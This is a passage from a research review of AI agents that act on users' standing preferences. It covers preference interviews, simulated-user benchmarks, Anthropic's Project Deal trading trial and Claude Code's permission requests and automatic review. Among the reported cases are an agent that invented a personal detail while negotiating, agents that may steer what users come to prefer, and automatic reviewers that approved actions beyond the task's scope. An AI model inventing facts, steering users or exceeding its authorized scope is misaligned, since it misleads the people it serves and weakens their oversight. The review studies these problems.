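| Most common answer | 59.3% | 40.7% |
| Agent with the interview | 69.4% | 40.0% |
| The person, two weeks later | 79.5% | Not measured |

Some of the contrast comes from the scoring. Dividing an agent's accuracy by the person's own consistency accounts for the limit that inconsistency puts on how often any agent can match that person. But it also raises every score, including that of a rule that ignores the individual. In the revised figures, the agent with the interview scores 87% on this measure, and guessing the most common answer for everyone scores 75%. If the people in the dilemma study would have repeated only half their answers two weeks later, their agents would score 80% on the same measure, which sounds like a success, but guessing the majority answer would score 81%.

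Scoring can't explain everything, though. Park and colleagues' agents were ten percentage points more accurate than guessing the most common answer, which is half the gap between that baseline and how consistently people repeated their own answers. The interviews gave these agents information about individuals that GPT-5 didn't get from the shorter interviews for the dilemmas.

The length of the interviews is probably not the reason, because accuracy on the survey fell only from 69.4% to 67.1% when Park and colleagues deleted a random 80% of each interview.

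The task is a better explanation, because many survey questions concern a person's background, habits and beliefs, which come up naturally when people tell their life story. Participants stated the answers to about one in ten questions outright in their interviews, and the interviews gave some basis for inferring about four in ten more. For instance, a participant who mentions being enrolled in school probably doesn't have a supervisor at work. A life story doesn't support a similar inference about how someone will deal with an unreliable friend.

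The same participants also played five economic games with real money, which directly tested this explanation. In one, the dictator game, a player decides how much of a sum to share with someone else. On a scale from 0 to 1, people's choices differed from their own choices two weeks later by 0.21 on average. Agents given the interviews had an error of 0.28, the same as predicting the group's average choice for everyone. Agents given only basic demographic facts had an error of 0.27. The interviews had helped agents predict survey answers, but they didn't help predict what the same people would do with money. Park and colleagues attribute this to the model's tendency to choose whatever would earn the most, which richer information about the person didn't correct.

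This is a problem for delegation, which mostly involves making decisions. An agent could accurately describe its user's politics and religion and still misjudge how generously the user would split a bill.

Interviews aren't obviously better than questionnaires. Agents given participants' answers to other survey questions predicted their answers to the General Social Survey as well as agents given interviews did, and giving agents both added about three points. The survey answers helped more with predicting attitudes, and the interviews helped more with work, religion and well-being. In the lottery experiment, too, the most useful information came from choices similar to those being predicted.

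More information made the agents more individual, which matters most to users with unusual tastes. With demographic facts alone, an agent agreed with a simulation of no particular person 75% of the time and with the real person 61% of the time. With the interview and survey together, it agreed with the simulation 64% of the time and with the real person 73% of the time.

### When everyone wants the same thing

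In all of these experiments, an agent could fail because people didn't know what they wanted or because they couldn't express it. Imas, Lee and Misra separated these two causes in *Agentic Interactions* (2026) by giving everyone the same goal. Participants wrote one set of instructions for an AI agent to negotiate the purchase of a used 2020 Toyota Camry and another for an agent to negotiate its sale. A seller who failed to make a deal could trade the car in for $18,000, and a buyer could get one from a dealer for $22,000, so there was $4,000 to divide. At a price of $19,000, for example, the buyer would gain $3,000 and the seller $1,000. Each participant's bonus rose with their average gain from the two roles.

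The experiment gave participants favorable conditions for writing instructions. They saw good and bad examples and could run unlimited trial negotiations before submitting. Since everyone was paid for the same result, differences in taste shouldn't have affected the outcome. Yet the results varied at least as much as when people negotiated with each other directly. Some variation is inevitable, because a language model can behave differently each time it gets the same instructions. But the text of the instructions, converted to numbers, explained 63% of the variation, and the writers' personal characteristics explained about 17%, even though the agents had no information about the writers. Using better models made little difference.

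*Agentic Interactions* calls the ability to instruct an agent well "machine fluency" and suggests that it could become a new source of inequality. Someone who knows exactly what an hour of travel is worth to them could still lose money to a person who writes better prompts. The lottery experiment also hints at this, since the advantage of choices over written instructions was smaller among subjects who were more comfortable with AI. A developer can reduce the burden by asking users to make a few choices instead of writing instructions. In a negotiation, the agent would still need to know how to bargain as well as what its user wants, but a company could supply the same bargaining tactics to every user.

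Haggling over a single price is much simpler than many real trades. Anthropic's field trial *Project Deal* went further by having Claude interview 69 employees about what they wanted to buy and sell before agents traded for them.

### Agents that users help to write

If people write poor instructions and a model writes good ones, one compromise is for the model to write a draft and the user to correct it. Fell (2026), in *Co-design of LLM-based preference agents*, tried this with 12 people in the UK on household energy, a subject few people have thought much about. GPT-5 turned each person's answers to a background survey into a description of their values, personality, home and attitudes. In an interview of about an hour, the participants corrected the description and added to it. They then answered three test scenarios, compared their answers with the agent's, and had the description revised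 if the agent had got their answers wrong.

The participants enjoyed the process, and ten of the 12 strongly agreed that their agent represented their preferences well. One somewhat agreed and one strongly disagreed. But when they gave these ratings, they had not seen how the agents did on a separate set of new scenarios, where agreement between agent and participant ranged from almost none to complete. Agents tended to do best where the participants all gave similar answers, and so where knowing the individual mattered least.

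The agents erred by always taking a side, usually a strong one, whereas human participants sometimes neither supported nor opposed a proposal. The agents also resembled each other far more than the people did. One new scenario, on a topic the interviews hadn't covered, was a proposal to slow down electric car charging when little renewable power was available. Whenever an agent and its user took opposite sides, the agent supported the proposal and the user opposed it. The users worried about needing the car in a hurry, while the agents wrote about the benefits to the power grid.

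Corrections could also go too far. One participant opposed a social tariff, a cheaper rate for customers who struggle with their bills. The agents tended not to reject such tariffs until the description explicitly included the person's preference for other kinds of help. When a later scenario included a social tariff, the corrected agent opposed it, but this time the participant was neutral.

Fell calls the process an "overtrust engine" and gives several reasons. Any mismatch in the interview led to a revision, so most people finished having just seen their agent get things right. People readily accept flattering general descriptions as specific to them, and they like things they helped make. Some participants preferred the agent's answer to their own and changed their minds. That could be a benefit if the agent helped them think, but it also raises apparent agreement without the agent learning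 anything about them. Participants can't tell whether the new view came from reflection or from the model's tendencies.

Twelve people are too few to measure how common any of this is, as Fell acknowledges, and some of the disagreement must be because people answer unfamiliar questions inconsistently. The result is more believable because it resembles the trial of advance directives, in which discussion reassured surrogates without improving their predictions. Users, not only developers, should therefore see how the agent does on decisions it hasn't worked on with them. An AI travel agent could hold back five pairs of flights during setup, have the user choose from each pair, and then show what it would have picked. If it gets two wrong, the user learns about errors they would have missed in an agreeable conversation.

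### Choices that lose their variety

An agent that passes such a test may still change what its user gets over many decisions. Suppose someone eating out chooses Italian food 60% of the time, Thai 30% and Ethiopian 10%, with no pattern the agent can detect. An agent that always books Italian will match 60% of these choices. One that chooses at random in the same proportions as the user will match only 46% (0.6² + 0.3² + 0.1²). A developer who aims for the highest match rate will build the first agent, which never books Thai or Ethiopian food.

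*The Basic B\*\*\*\* Effect* (Matz, Klugescheid and colleagues, 2025) tested how well GPT-4o's choices reflected the preferences of 1,000 Facebook users. For each user, GPT-4o chose one page from each of 50 pairs, made up entirely of pages the user had chosen to follow. A generic agent knew nothing about the user, while a personalized one had the user's age and gender, ten other pages they followed and a summary of their posts. Random picks from the same pairs served as the baseline. Since the user liked both pages in every pair, no single pick was a mistake, but together the picks misrepresented the user's tastes. Both agents favored more popular pages, the generic one more strongly. Both also covered a narrower range of topics than the random picks, and the personalized agent's range was the narrower of the two.

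A second experiment compared agents with people making fresh choices. The 348 participants each picked 10 to 15 titles from catalogs of 150 movies, books or podcasts, and the personalized agent worked from a summary of their ChatGPT history. The results were more mixed than the first experiment's. The generic agent's picks were much more popular than people's own, but also more varied. The personalized agent's picks were less popular than people's own, so personalization avoided pushing people toward the same titles as everyone else. These picks covered as many categories as people's own, but were somewhat more alike in content.

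More variety was lost when agents picked titles one at a time instead of all together, and when they had the user's earlier choices from the same catalog instead of a general summary. But choices that resemble the decision ahead are also the best information for predicting it, and in this experiment they best preserved the differences between adventurous and conventional users. The models, GPT-4o and GPT-5-mini, are no longer new, but the restaurant arithmetic doesn't depend on the model.

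Losing variety matters only for some purchases. Few people want variety in airline booking fees, for example. For meals, films and holidays, a user could state a preference about the whole series, such as "somewhere new every third time". Matz and colleagues suggest letting people control how much the agent explores.

### New combinations, new attributes and changes

The experiments best support delegating choices between new combinations of known attributes. Even then, seeing all 13 of a person's lottery choices raised the match rate by only nine points compared with having no information about the person, and an ordinary formula did as well as a language model. A developer who already has users' choices should try the formula first, because it is easier to check and can provide an estimate of its uncertainty.

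A language model ought to have the advantage with new attributes, but the results are discouraging. The energy agents had no information about cars, yet they gave the model's default answers as if they were the user's. This is another form of the bullfight problem. A company might try to solve it by making the agent support each unfamiliar decision with a quote from the user, and ask the user if it can't find one. That would catch cases where the record is empty but wouldn't make the others safe, because in the dilemma study GPT-5 was right 43% of the time when the interview contained relevant evidence and 41% when it didn't. Only an explicit statement about the kind of situation at hand, such as "I don't want to watch animals suffer", would justify much confidence, and users hardly ever made such statements unprompted.

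None of the experiments tested whether an agent could keep up with a change in the user's circumstances. The lottery subjects did everything in one session. Park and colleagues questioned people again after two weeks, but only to measure the consistency of their answers. A proper test would interview people, wait six months or a year, and score the old agent separately on those who had since had a child, lost a job or hurt a knee. It would also have to give some of the agents access to a calendar or recent messages, to see whether they detect the changes. The participant who opposed a social tariff in the interview and was neutral about one later shows how hard the scoring would be. The participant may have changed their mind or seen a difference between the two proposals, and the agent's record doesn't show which because it contained only the instruction to oppose.

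## Tests of agents that question the user first

In the dilemma experiment, GPT-5 could read an hour of each person's answers, but those answers almost never included a statement about the kind of situation it had to predict. An agent that questions its user before acting can ask for such statements directly. Researchers have tried this with real people and, more often, with simulated users, usually language models. How well this works depends a lot on whether the user knows the answers.

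### Open questions and chosen comparisons

In *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models* (2025, first posted in 2023), Li, Tamkin and colleagues had GPT-4 question people for five minutes and then predict their decisions. They tried three versions of this method, which they called GATE. In one, GPT-4 invented examples for people to judge, such as an article about fusion cuisine. In another, it asked yes-or-no questions, and in the third, it asked open questions about things like hobbies. Other participants instead spent up to five minutes describing their preferences in writing.

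Each of the 388 participants then said which of 16 articles they would read, in which of 28 situations stealing a loaf of bread would be acceptable, or which of 54 strings of text looked like valid email addresses. GPT-4's open questions led to better predictions than written descriptions for the articles and email addresses, and to about equally good predictions for the bread question. Participants found answering questions no more demanding than writing a description.

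The score averaged improvement over the whole five minutes, so it rewarded methods that learned quickly. By the end of the five minutes, the advantage of questions over other methods was not always statistically significant. Questions may therefore help most with users who would give up after two minutes.

GPT-4 also had an advantage over the interviewer in the dilemma experiment because its instructions named the task. It could ask what people read instead of asking about their lives in general. An agent collecting standing preferences is somewhere in between, because it can be told that it will book flights but not which flights will be on sale.

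Handa and colleagues built a system called OPEN that relies less on the language model. GPT-4 names ten attributes of news articles and ranks them by likely importance. A Bayesian program then picks the comparison with the highest expected information gain, and GPT-4 turns it into a question with two sample articles. After each answer, the program updates its estimates of the weight the person gives each attribute.

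About 40 people were assigned to each version of the system, and its predictions were tested on 15 pairs of *New York Times* articles. The full system did best. Accuracy fell when GPT-4 chose the comparisons, and also when GPT-4 made the predictions from the same answers. But when GPT-4 made the predictions, open questions worked far better than comparisons. Questions should therefore suit whatever will use the answers. A formula needs comparisons, while a language model can do more with an explanation in the user's own words. *GUIDE* (2026) also uses language models as an interface to a structured procedure, because a model alone does not explicitly track its uncertainty about the user.

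Handa and colleagues also had people rank the ten attributes. Predictions from these rankings were less accurate than those from the weights the program had learned. They conclude that people find weights much harder to specify than rankings. The experiment didn't ask anyone to state weights, so it directly shows only that a ranking isn't enough. In the earlier flight example, too, a ranking alone gave a very different value for an hour than the user's points did. An agent can ask for a ranking to decide what to ask about next, then estimate the weights from the user's choices.

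### Preferences that users can't state yet

GATE and OPEN both need users who can answer their questions. For example, some cheap plane tickets require a "self-transfer", where the traveler has to collect their bags and check in again between flights. A user who has never heard of this can't say how much they would pay to avoid it.

*Beyond expert users* (Saracay, Schmidt and Guestrin, 2026) divides attributes by what a person needs before forming a preference, using categories from information economics.

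| Category | What the user needs | Example for flights |
|---|---|---|
| Search | A question | The highest acceptable fare |
| Experience | Examples to react to | How tiring an itinerary looks |
| Credence | An explanation | Whether a self-transfer is acceptable |

In a study to check that people differ in this way, 25 participants answered questions about ten attributes of a sweater. For each attribute, they could state a preference, say they didn't care, or ask for examples or an explanation. Everyone asked for help at least once, and 44% asked for both examples and explanations. Participants stated a preference 85% of the time after seeing examples and 75% of the time after an explanation.

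Those percentages are shares of requests for help, not of people. Any written answer other than "I don't care" counted as a preference, so a guess typed just to finish the form would have counted too. Saracay and colleagues didn't test whether participants would give the same answer a week later or buy a sweater that matched it. They recruited by word of mouth, and most participants were probably under 30, so the percentages may not hold for other people.

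The study still supports adding "show me examples" and "explain this" to a preference form, alongside "I don't mind". Letting users choose among these options is better than deciding for them, because gender was the only attribute that fell into the same category for every participant.

Saracay and colleagues then built CoShop, a test in which agents recommend clothes, movies or books to simulated users. Each simulated user represents a real person from a shopping or ratings dataset, and the agent tries to find the last item that person bought or rated highly. At first the simulated user can state only a few preferences. It becomes aware of others when the agent asks a question, shows an example or gives an explanation, depending on the category. After up to five turns of conversation, the agent searches the catalog and recommends five items, and the simulated user picks one.

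Claude Sonnet 4.6 found the right item 94.3% of the time when it received every preference at the start. When it had to learn the preferences through conversation, the simulated user ended up with the right item 27.6% of the time. GPT-5.2 scored 57.0% when simulated users could answer any question, and 27.7% when some attributes required examples or explanations.

The agents' behavior explains much of the drop. All five models typically gave no explanations, even though their instructions described the three categories. GPT-5.2 ended 37% of its conversations after two turns and used a fifth of its questions to confirm things users had already said clearly. Most of the models showed examples but described them poorly. When Saracay and colleagues replaced GPT-4.1 mini's descriptions with complete ones, its success rate rose from 36% to 46%. A travel agent could likewise list baggage rules,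 terminal changes and arrival times for each sample flight, as well as the fare and the hours.

However, the 27.6% figure doesn't estimate how often real shoppers would be satisfied, because the simulated user had to end up with one particular item from a catalog of at least 26,000, whereas a real shopper might be happy with any of dozens of sweaters. CoShop also treats every recorded feature of that item as something the user wanted, about 37 preferences for an item of clothing and 88 for a movie or book. Its rule for sorting attributes, which uses purchase history, sometimes gives odd results. For all 100 simulated readers, it classifies the author's name as an attribute that requires an explanation. Newer models than those tested might also explain more without prompting.

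With complete descriptions and a full set of preferences, simulated users chose better options from the five recommendations than the agent's top picks. This is a reason to keep the user involved. For an expensive purchase, an agent could narrow the options to a few and let the user make the final choice.

### Preferences that appear or give way

*ACCORD* (2026) tests what happens when preferences come up or change partway through shopping or planning a trip. It has four kinds of preference. Claude Sonnet 4.5, the best of the five models tested, received these scores, where 1 means satisfying every preference of that kind:

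| Kind of preference | Example | Shopping | Travel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firm but unmentioned | Direct flights only | 0.80 | 0.88 |
| Flexible | A king-size bed, though another would do | 0.93 | 0.93 |
| Impossible, with a fallback | An upgrade under $150, or under $200 if necessary | 0.82 | 0.61 |
| Triggered by information | Checked luggage, once an option includes it | 0.23 | 0.65 |

Scores for flexible preferences are high partly because an agent gets some credit even when it fails to satisfy one. The shopping score for triggered preferences is imprecise because the 100 scenarios included only about 35 of them. For most models, impossible travel preferences were about as hard as triggered ones or harder. To handle an impossible preference, the agent has to learn what the user wants, notice that nobody offers it, and ask what the user would accept instead.

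Every model satisfied all of the preferences in fewer than 30% of the scenarios. A model can score this low while satisfying most preferences, because a travel scenario has about 11 of them. An agent that satisfied each one 90% of the time, independently of the others, would satisfy all 11 only 31% of the time. But a single missed preference may matter a lot to users who are away when the agent books.

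Telling the models to check for uncertainty before each step didn't help much. The stronger models behaved much as before, while Llama 3.1 70B asked so many questions that its completion rate on travel tasks fell from 95.7% to 22.5%. This suggests that telling a model to ask when it's unsure is a poor substitute for estimating how useful the answer would be.

Some of these conversations could happen during setup. If a user wants nonstop flights under $600, the agent can ask, "If there aren't any, should I pay more, accept a stop or wait for you?" The user then chooses a fallback while there is still time to think about it.

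An agent can know a user's preferences and still fail to act on them. In *ADAPT* (Patel, Puig and colleagues, 2025), Llama 3.1 70B made breakfast for 16 simulated users in a text-based simulation. It satisfied about 28% of their preferences when it never asked questions and 34% when it asked a couple unprompted. Forcing it to ask before every action, about 22 times per breakfast, raised this to about 51%. When it was given all the preferences at the start, it still satisfied only 65.5%. For example, it sometimes fetched the butter and toasted the bread but didn't butter the toast.

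Llama 3.1 is an old model, and newer ones should make fewer such mistakes. The comparison is still worth copying, because testing an agent with complete preferences first lets a developer tell whether later errors come from poor questions or poor execution. In CoShop, Claude Sonnet 4.6 could do the task when given the user's preferences. In the breakfast test, the model failed to meet about a third of the preferences even when given all of them, so better questions couldn't have fixed those failures.

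Users differ in how often they want an agent to check with them. In *PrefIx*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) treat this as a preference in its own right. Their simulated users have habits that reveal, for example, how often they want to confirm an action or how they want the agent to handle errors. Agents that adapted to these habits scored 7.6% higher on average for user experience. Language models did the scoring, and their ratings agreed moderately to strongly with people's. An agent could also ask users during setup how much checking they want, which would add one question.

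### Carrying answers over to new tasks

Most of these tests use the answers immediately, for a single purchase or meal, but standing preferences have to last longer. *Learning Transferable Latent User Preferences for Human-Aligned Decision Making* (Hyk and Saisubramanian, 2026) describes a system called CLIPR that turns a conversation into a short list of written rules and applies them to later decisions. The user accepts or corrects each decision. If accuracy drops unexpectedly, the system can ask another question and revise the rules.

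Thirty people aged 18 to 30 answered up to five open questions about food, drink and other kitchen preferences. Hyk and Saisubramanian then compared CLIPR with GATE, which used the conversation instead of a list of rules.

| | Familiar kinds of request | New kinds of request |
|---|---|---|
| CLIPR | 84.0% | 87.3% |
| GATE | 69.5% | 85.3% |

CLIPR did clearly better than GATE on familiar requests, though it could also learn from corrections and further questions. Hyk and Saisubramanian report no significant advantage on new requests. Both methods did better on the new requests, so those were probably easier. The study therefore can't show how much accuracy is lost when preferences learned in one setting are applied in another.

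The new requests involved different objects, occasions or wording, but the same seven preferences, such as for hot or cold drinks. Success on them shows that a model can recognize a known preference in an unfamiliar form. This could help an agent identify "a traditional performance" as a bullfight if it knows its user opposes cruelty to animals, but not if it has never learned how the user feels about animals.

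Written rules that came from one model often worked for other models, so users could keep them when they switched models. Users can also read and correct the rules, and careful checking is worthwhile because a rule can differ from what the user asked for. In one published excerpt, a participant asked to avoid caffeine after 2 p.m., but CLIPR wrote a rule against caffeine after lunch, which would rule out a 1 p.m. coffee for someone who eats at noon. Yet 29 of the 30 participants agreed that the rules represented their preferences accurately.

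CLIPR accepts a new rule only if it does at least as well as the old one on decisions made since the last revision. This protects users from a careless answer, but it can preserve an outdated preference. Suppose the traveler accepted the cheapest flight on eight trips, had the knee operation, and then rejected it on the next two. The old rule fits eight of the ten decisions. "Take the shortest flight" might fit only the last two, so the system would reject it, even if the traveler had explained about the knee. Hyk and Saisubramanian assume that preferences stay stable and designed the check to catch mistakes in elicitation. A travel agent would need to give recent decisions more weight or let users say that a preference has changed.

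### Helping users decide without deciding for them

An agent that explains a self-transfer before asking about it helps the user give a more informed answer, but the explanation can also influence that answer. A self-transfer could sound pleasant if the agent describes the chance to stretch your legs between flights, or awful if it describes a queue at passport control. A user who knows nothing else about self-transfers has little to weigh against the description.

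The best evidence that questions needn't steer people comes from the GATE experiments. Li and colleagues compared the test answers of people GPT-4 had questioned with those of people who had only written a description of their preferences. For most test questions, about the same share of each group said yes. But individual answers could have shifted in opposite directions and cancelled out. GPT-4 was also only asking questions, not selling anything or explaining unfamiliar products. Li and colleagues warn that this kind of interaction could lead users to put too much weight on a model's predictions.

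Participants sometimes noticed when a model was leading the conversation. One person who answered GPT-4's open questions in the OPEN study said the model behaved "as though it had its own 'agenda'" and ignored much of what they wrote.

One argument for giving users examples and explanations is that leaving them uninformed isn't neutral. A traveler who buys a self-transfer without knowing what it is, because it is $80 cheaper, hasn't expressed a view about self-transfers. If the aim is to do what users would endorse on reflection, they need the relevant facts. Saracay and colleagues argue similarly for teaching users about a product before asking them to choose.

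That is a good argument for giving users facts, but not for telling them how to feel about those facts. "You will collect your bags and check in again, and if you miss the second flight you may have to buy a new ticket" helps the user decide, while "Most travelers find this stressful" pressures them, even if it is true. The choice of facts can also mislead. A company that earns more from expensive tickets could accurately describe every drawback of the cheap ones and leave out the drawbacks of the expensive ones.

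Steering is especially hard to detect with a match rate. If the agent persuades users to want what it would have bought anyway, its predictions will improve without it learning anything about them. A developer can test for steering by randomly assigning new users to see different sets of examples. Suppose 70% of those who see one set ask the agent to avoid long layovers, compared with 45% of those who see another. The choice of examples would then have determined the answer for at least a quarter of users.

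The agent should also store the explanation or examples it gave the user along with the answer. If the user later complains about a booking, they can see what they knew when they stated the preference. An answer from someone who first heard of self-transfers thirty seconds earlier deserves less trust than one from someone who has missed a connection. The agent could ask the first person again before the first expensive booking that depends on their answer.

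### What simulated users can't show

Simulated users let researchers run thousands of conversations cheaply, but most of them have a fixed set of preferences for the agent to discover. In CoShop, the right answer is whatever the real person being simulated last bought. If an agent praises polyester, the simulated user may become aware of its preference about fabric, but that preference will still match the item the person bought. CoShop therefore can't detect whether an agent is steering users' preferences, and training an agent on it wouldn't discourage biased explanations.

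For the same reason, these tests can't show whether a conversation helped someone form a preference they will still hold next month. In ACCORD, the scenario contains the fallbacks and triggered preferences from the start, with rules for when to reveal them, so the preferences only seem to change. Hyk and Saisubramanian told their simulated user never to invent a preference and to express uncertainty about anything its profile didn't cover. A real person might invent a preference just to be polite, such as choosing row 14 over row 16.

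The simulated user's rules can also determine which method performs best. In ACCORD, the simulated user reveals a triggered preference only if the agent mentions the relevant attribute, and deflects general questions. A real traveler might remember the ski bag when asked "Is there anything else I should know?" In CoShop, a suitable explanation always gets the simulated user to state a preference, whereas people in the sweater study did so only 75% of the time after an explanation.

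Simulated users also talk differently from people. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, had 451 people do 165 customer service tasks that researchers normally give to simulated users, and compared the results with those of 31 simulators. The simulators were too cooperative, gave too much information at once, and quietly changed course when the agent made a mistake, whereas people would have objected. This made the agents look more successful than they were with people. On an index of resemblance to human users, the best simulator scored 76.0 and people scored 92.7. More capable models weren't reliably more realistic simulators.

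*Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) compared simulated users with people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. Agents appeared to perform better with simulated users than with people on moderately difficult tasks, and worse on hard ones. Changing the model that played the user moved an agent's success rate by as much as nine percentage points, which is more than many of the differences between agents that such tests are meant to measure.

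In the CLIPR study, a developer who saw only the simulated results for familiar kitchen requests would have chosen the method that did worse with people. With a simulated user, GATE got 100% of these requests right and CLIPR got 94.6%. With people, GATE fell to 69.5% and CLIPR to 84.0%. GATE could ask 15 questions in the simulation but at most five in the study with people, which may explain part of its larger drop.

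Some problems with simulated users remain when people replace them, because researchers can give people scripts too. In Zhou and colleagues' study, participants played customers whose goals came from written instructions. The study could show how people react to a confused agent, but not whether the agent's questions helped them work out what they wanted.

Simulated users are most useful for finding failures that don't depend on how realistic the user is. An agent that never explains anything, even to a simulated user who always understands explanations, will have the same problem with real users. A high score is weaker evidence, since the agent may have succeeded only because the simulated user was patient, consistent and already had an answer.

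## Field trials, product records and surveys

In Anthropic's Project Deal trial in December 2025, 69 employees let AI agents sell their belongings and shop for them. The agents asked them no questions while trading. Unlike tests with simulated users, the trial required people to hand over the goods their agents had sold and take home whatever the agents had bought.

Claude first interviewed each employee for under ten minutes. It asked what they wanted to sell and might like to buy, at what prices, and how their agent should behave. The answers became the agent's standing instructions. The agents, each with $100 to spend, then traded with one another on the company's Slack and closed 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total.

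### Prices, manners and a second snowboard

The interviews mostly collected thresholds, which seem to have mattered more than instructions about style. Anthropic had Claude pick out the employees who had asked for tough bargaining, such as one who told his agent to "negotiate hard and lowball at first". Their items sold for about $6 more than other people's, but their asking prices were also about $26 higher, which explained almost all of the gap. Tough instructions didn't help buyers pay less either. The agents did follow instructions about style. For example, when one employee asked for an exasperated cowboy down on his luck, the agent haggled in character.

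An agent can follow an asking price more easily than a negotiating style, because it can check every offer against the price. But the asking prices were not assigned at random, and people who named high prices may have owned better things. The trial was also too small to rule out an effect of style. For buyers, the estimate is consistent with tough instructions saving about $3 an item or costing more than $4, when the median item sold for $12. So the result doesn't really contradict the laboratory negotiations over a used car, where the wording of people's instructions made a large difference.

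One employee's agent bought him a snowboard identical to the one he already owned. Anthropic found it uncanny that the agent had matched his taste so well, but acknowledged that a person probably wouldn't have bought the same board twice. A test that measured only whether he liked the board would count this as a success, even though a second board was worth less to him than the first. The agent needed to know more about what he already owned. Asking him whether he had a board like this would have prevented the purchase, but the agents couldn't ask anything once trading began.

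Agents also made up details they hadn't been given. While two agents were arranging for one employee to spend a day with another's dog, one of them said it had been slow to reply because it was moving into a new place. Anthropic suspects that Claude was playing the part of a person chatting online. The invention did no harm here, but an agent could also make up details that affect its user, such as when they are free.

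### Worse deals that nobody noticed

The agents traded in four copies of the market at once, but employees exchanged goods based on the trades in only one. In that copy and one other, every agent ran on Claude Opus 4.5. In the other two, each person had a 50% chance of being assigned Claude Haiku 4.5, a weaker model.

People with Haiku, the weaker model, completed about two fewer deals on average than people with Opus, and the same item sold for $3.64 less when Haiku was selling. One broken bicycle sold to the same buyer for $65 with Opus and $38 with Haiku. Yet participants rated the two models' deals almost equally fair, at 4.05 and 4.06 on a seven-point scale. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their results with Opus and 11 with Haiku, a split that could easily arise by chance.

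The owner of a bicycle that sold for $38 has to know that $65 was available to see what is wrong with the sale. Participants saw their results from all four markets before ranking them, so they could have compared prices. But each set of results also contained different purchases, and participants may have cared more about getting a book they wanted than about a few dollars.

The fairness scale ran from "unfair to one party" to "unfair to the other", with 4 in the middle. If the two ends stood for the buyer and the seller, an agent that sold for too little and paid too much would err in opposite directions on the scale, and its average could still be near 4. With only 28 rankings, Anthropic could also have missed a real preference for the better model.

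All 186 deals that people carried out came from a market where everyone had the stronger model, so nobody had to live with a deal made by a weaker one. The participants were also volunteers who worked for the company that makes the agent, traded with colleagues and spent money the company gave them. In the survey afterwards, 46% said they would pay for such a service, but this is little evidence of how strangers would spend their own savings. The largest gap for judging standing preferences is that participants never made the same trades themselves, so we can't measure how often the agents' choices matched theirs and have only a report that they were broadly content.

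A developer could make bad deals easier to spot by showing users the offers an agent turned down as well as the one it took. If the agent turned down flight A and booked flight B, the receipt would list both.

### Standing permissions for a coding agent

Claude Code normally asks for the user's approval before running a command that could change something. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of these requests but reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for the work as a whole.

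A 97% approval rate doesn't prove that people have stopped reading the requests. If 3 commands in 100 deserve refusal, a careful user and one who refuses 3 at random both approve 97%. Better evidence comes from an experiment in which 1,053 paid testers worked on coding tasks and, partway through, saw a request to run a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% among people who had already answered 50 or more requests. The testers weren't working on their own projects, though, and might have looked more closely if their own files had been at risk.

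Plans may get more attention because they come up less often and concern things users have views about. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), which analyzed about 400,000 sessions, found that people typically make most of the decisions about what to do and leave Claude most of the decisions about how to do it. An agent also learns more from answers about plans. Measured by entropy, a question that users answer "yes" 97% of the time supplies at most about 0.19 bits on average, compared with 0.96 bits for one they answer "yes" 61% of the time. The smaller questions can still be worth asking, because a rare "no" could save a database, but the answers are unlikely to reveal much about the user.

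Many people have written rules to stop the requests. In June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had created at least one standing permission for shell commands, the typed instructions that control a computer. Some rules allowed any command (5%). Others allowed any program in a language such as Python (43%), which is nearly as broad, because a Python program can delete files or send them to a stranger. Anthropic doesn't make clear whether those are percentages of all active users or only of those with rules. If they are of all active users, almost everyone who wrote a rule wrote an extremely broad one. If they are only of those with rules, about half did. Either way, people who wanted Claude to run one test script without asking had often given it permission to do almost anything.

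These rules are clearly standing preferences, but they are probably poor evidence of what people want. A user who writes one after the tenth interruption is annoyed by the questions and may have no view about what the agent should be free to delete. Anthropic seems to agree. Its automatic mode, in which a second program reviews each command, ignores the broadest permissions and keeps the narrower ones. Most users would likely approve on reflection, but the company is still deciding that its customers didn't mean what they wrote, although the old permissions return when the user leaves automatic mode.

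The company published these figures to argue for making automatic mode the default, so it had a reason to emphasize how badly people review requests. It also reported that automatic mode blocked 89% of the dangerous commands in the experiment with paid testers. Automatic review did worse in an outside study of a different mistake, approving actions that go beyond what the task allows. *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (2026) tested Claude Code and two rival products, whose automatic reviewers wrongly approved between 54% and 93% of such actions when working from the user's original request.

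The two results are compatible because a program can recognize an obviously destructive command without knowing limits the user never mentioned. Of the 143 actions that went too far, 132 broke rules that appeared in neither the request nor the output of the agents' tools. When the researchers stated the rules explicitly and reran the tasks, none of the agents tried to break them. This strongly supports explicit, narrow permissions, but the researchers already knew which rules the tasks would test, whereas a user has to think of them beforehand.

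### Where people want a say

Few of the people in these product records were probably delegating flights or emails. Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues (2026), in *What to Delegate, What to Preserve*, asked 289 US adults how much of a task they would want an AI system to do if it could do all of it. Their survey covered a wider range of tasks, with 45 scenarios in nine areas of life, and each person answered questions about one scenario from each area.

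Travel had the highest average, between "a moderate amount" and "a lot", just ahead of communication. Mental health and emotional support came last. Even for travel, only 21% of answers were "the entire amount". The travel scenarios included packing lists and restaurant suggestions as well as booking, so the average doesn't show how many people would let an agent buy a ticket. The median one-time payment people would make for help with travel was $5, tied for the lowest of the nine areas.

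Respondents who wanted at least a little automation could describe how the AI should do the task. Some wanted the final say, such as one who wanted an agent to find appointment times but "ask for my approval before confirming". Wheeler and colleagues conclude that people prefer to let AI do much of the work while keeping final authority. Their data offer only modest support for this, since 8.8% of the answers explicitly mentioned reviewing, approving or overriding what the AI did, while 48% asked it to carry out the task or produce the result itself.

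People may leave out an approval step because they don't want one or because they take it for granted. The experiment in *Assistant or Actor?* suggests that they sometimes take it for granted. Twenty computer science students had an agent draft and send an email to a professor, and the agent sent it without showing them the draft. When asked afterwards what had been confusing or risky, all 20 mentioned the missing confirmation. The students also rated how much they wanted the agent to ask first, on a five-point scale. The email task scored 4.65, and none of the other four tasks scored above 2.85.

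High stakes alone didn't produce this reaction. Checking which version of an assignment to hand in was meant to be the most serious task, but it scored only 2.40. In that task the agent only named a file, which the student could look at before doing anything. The email had already reached someone else and couldn't be recalled. Only one task involved contacting another person, so the study can't separate the effect of an action being irreversible from the effect of others seeing it.

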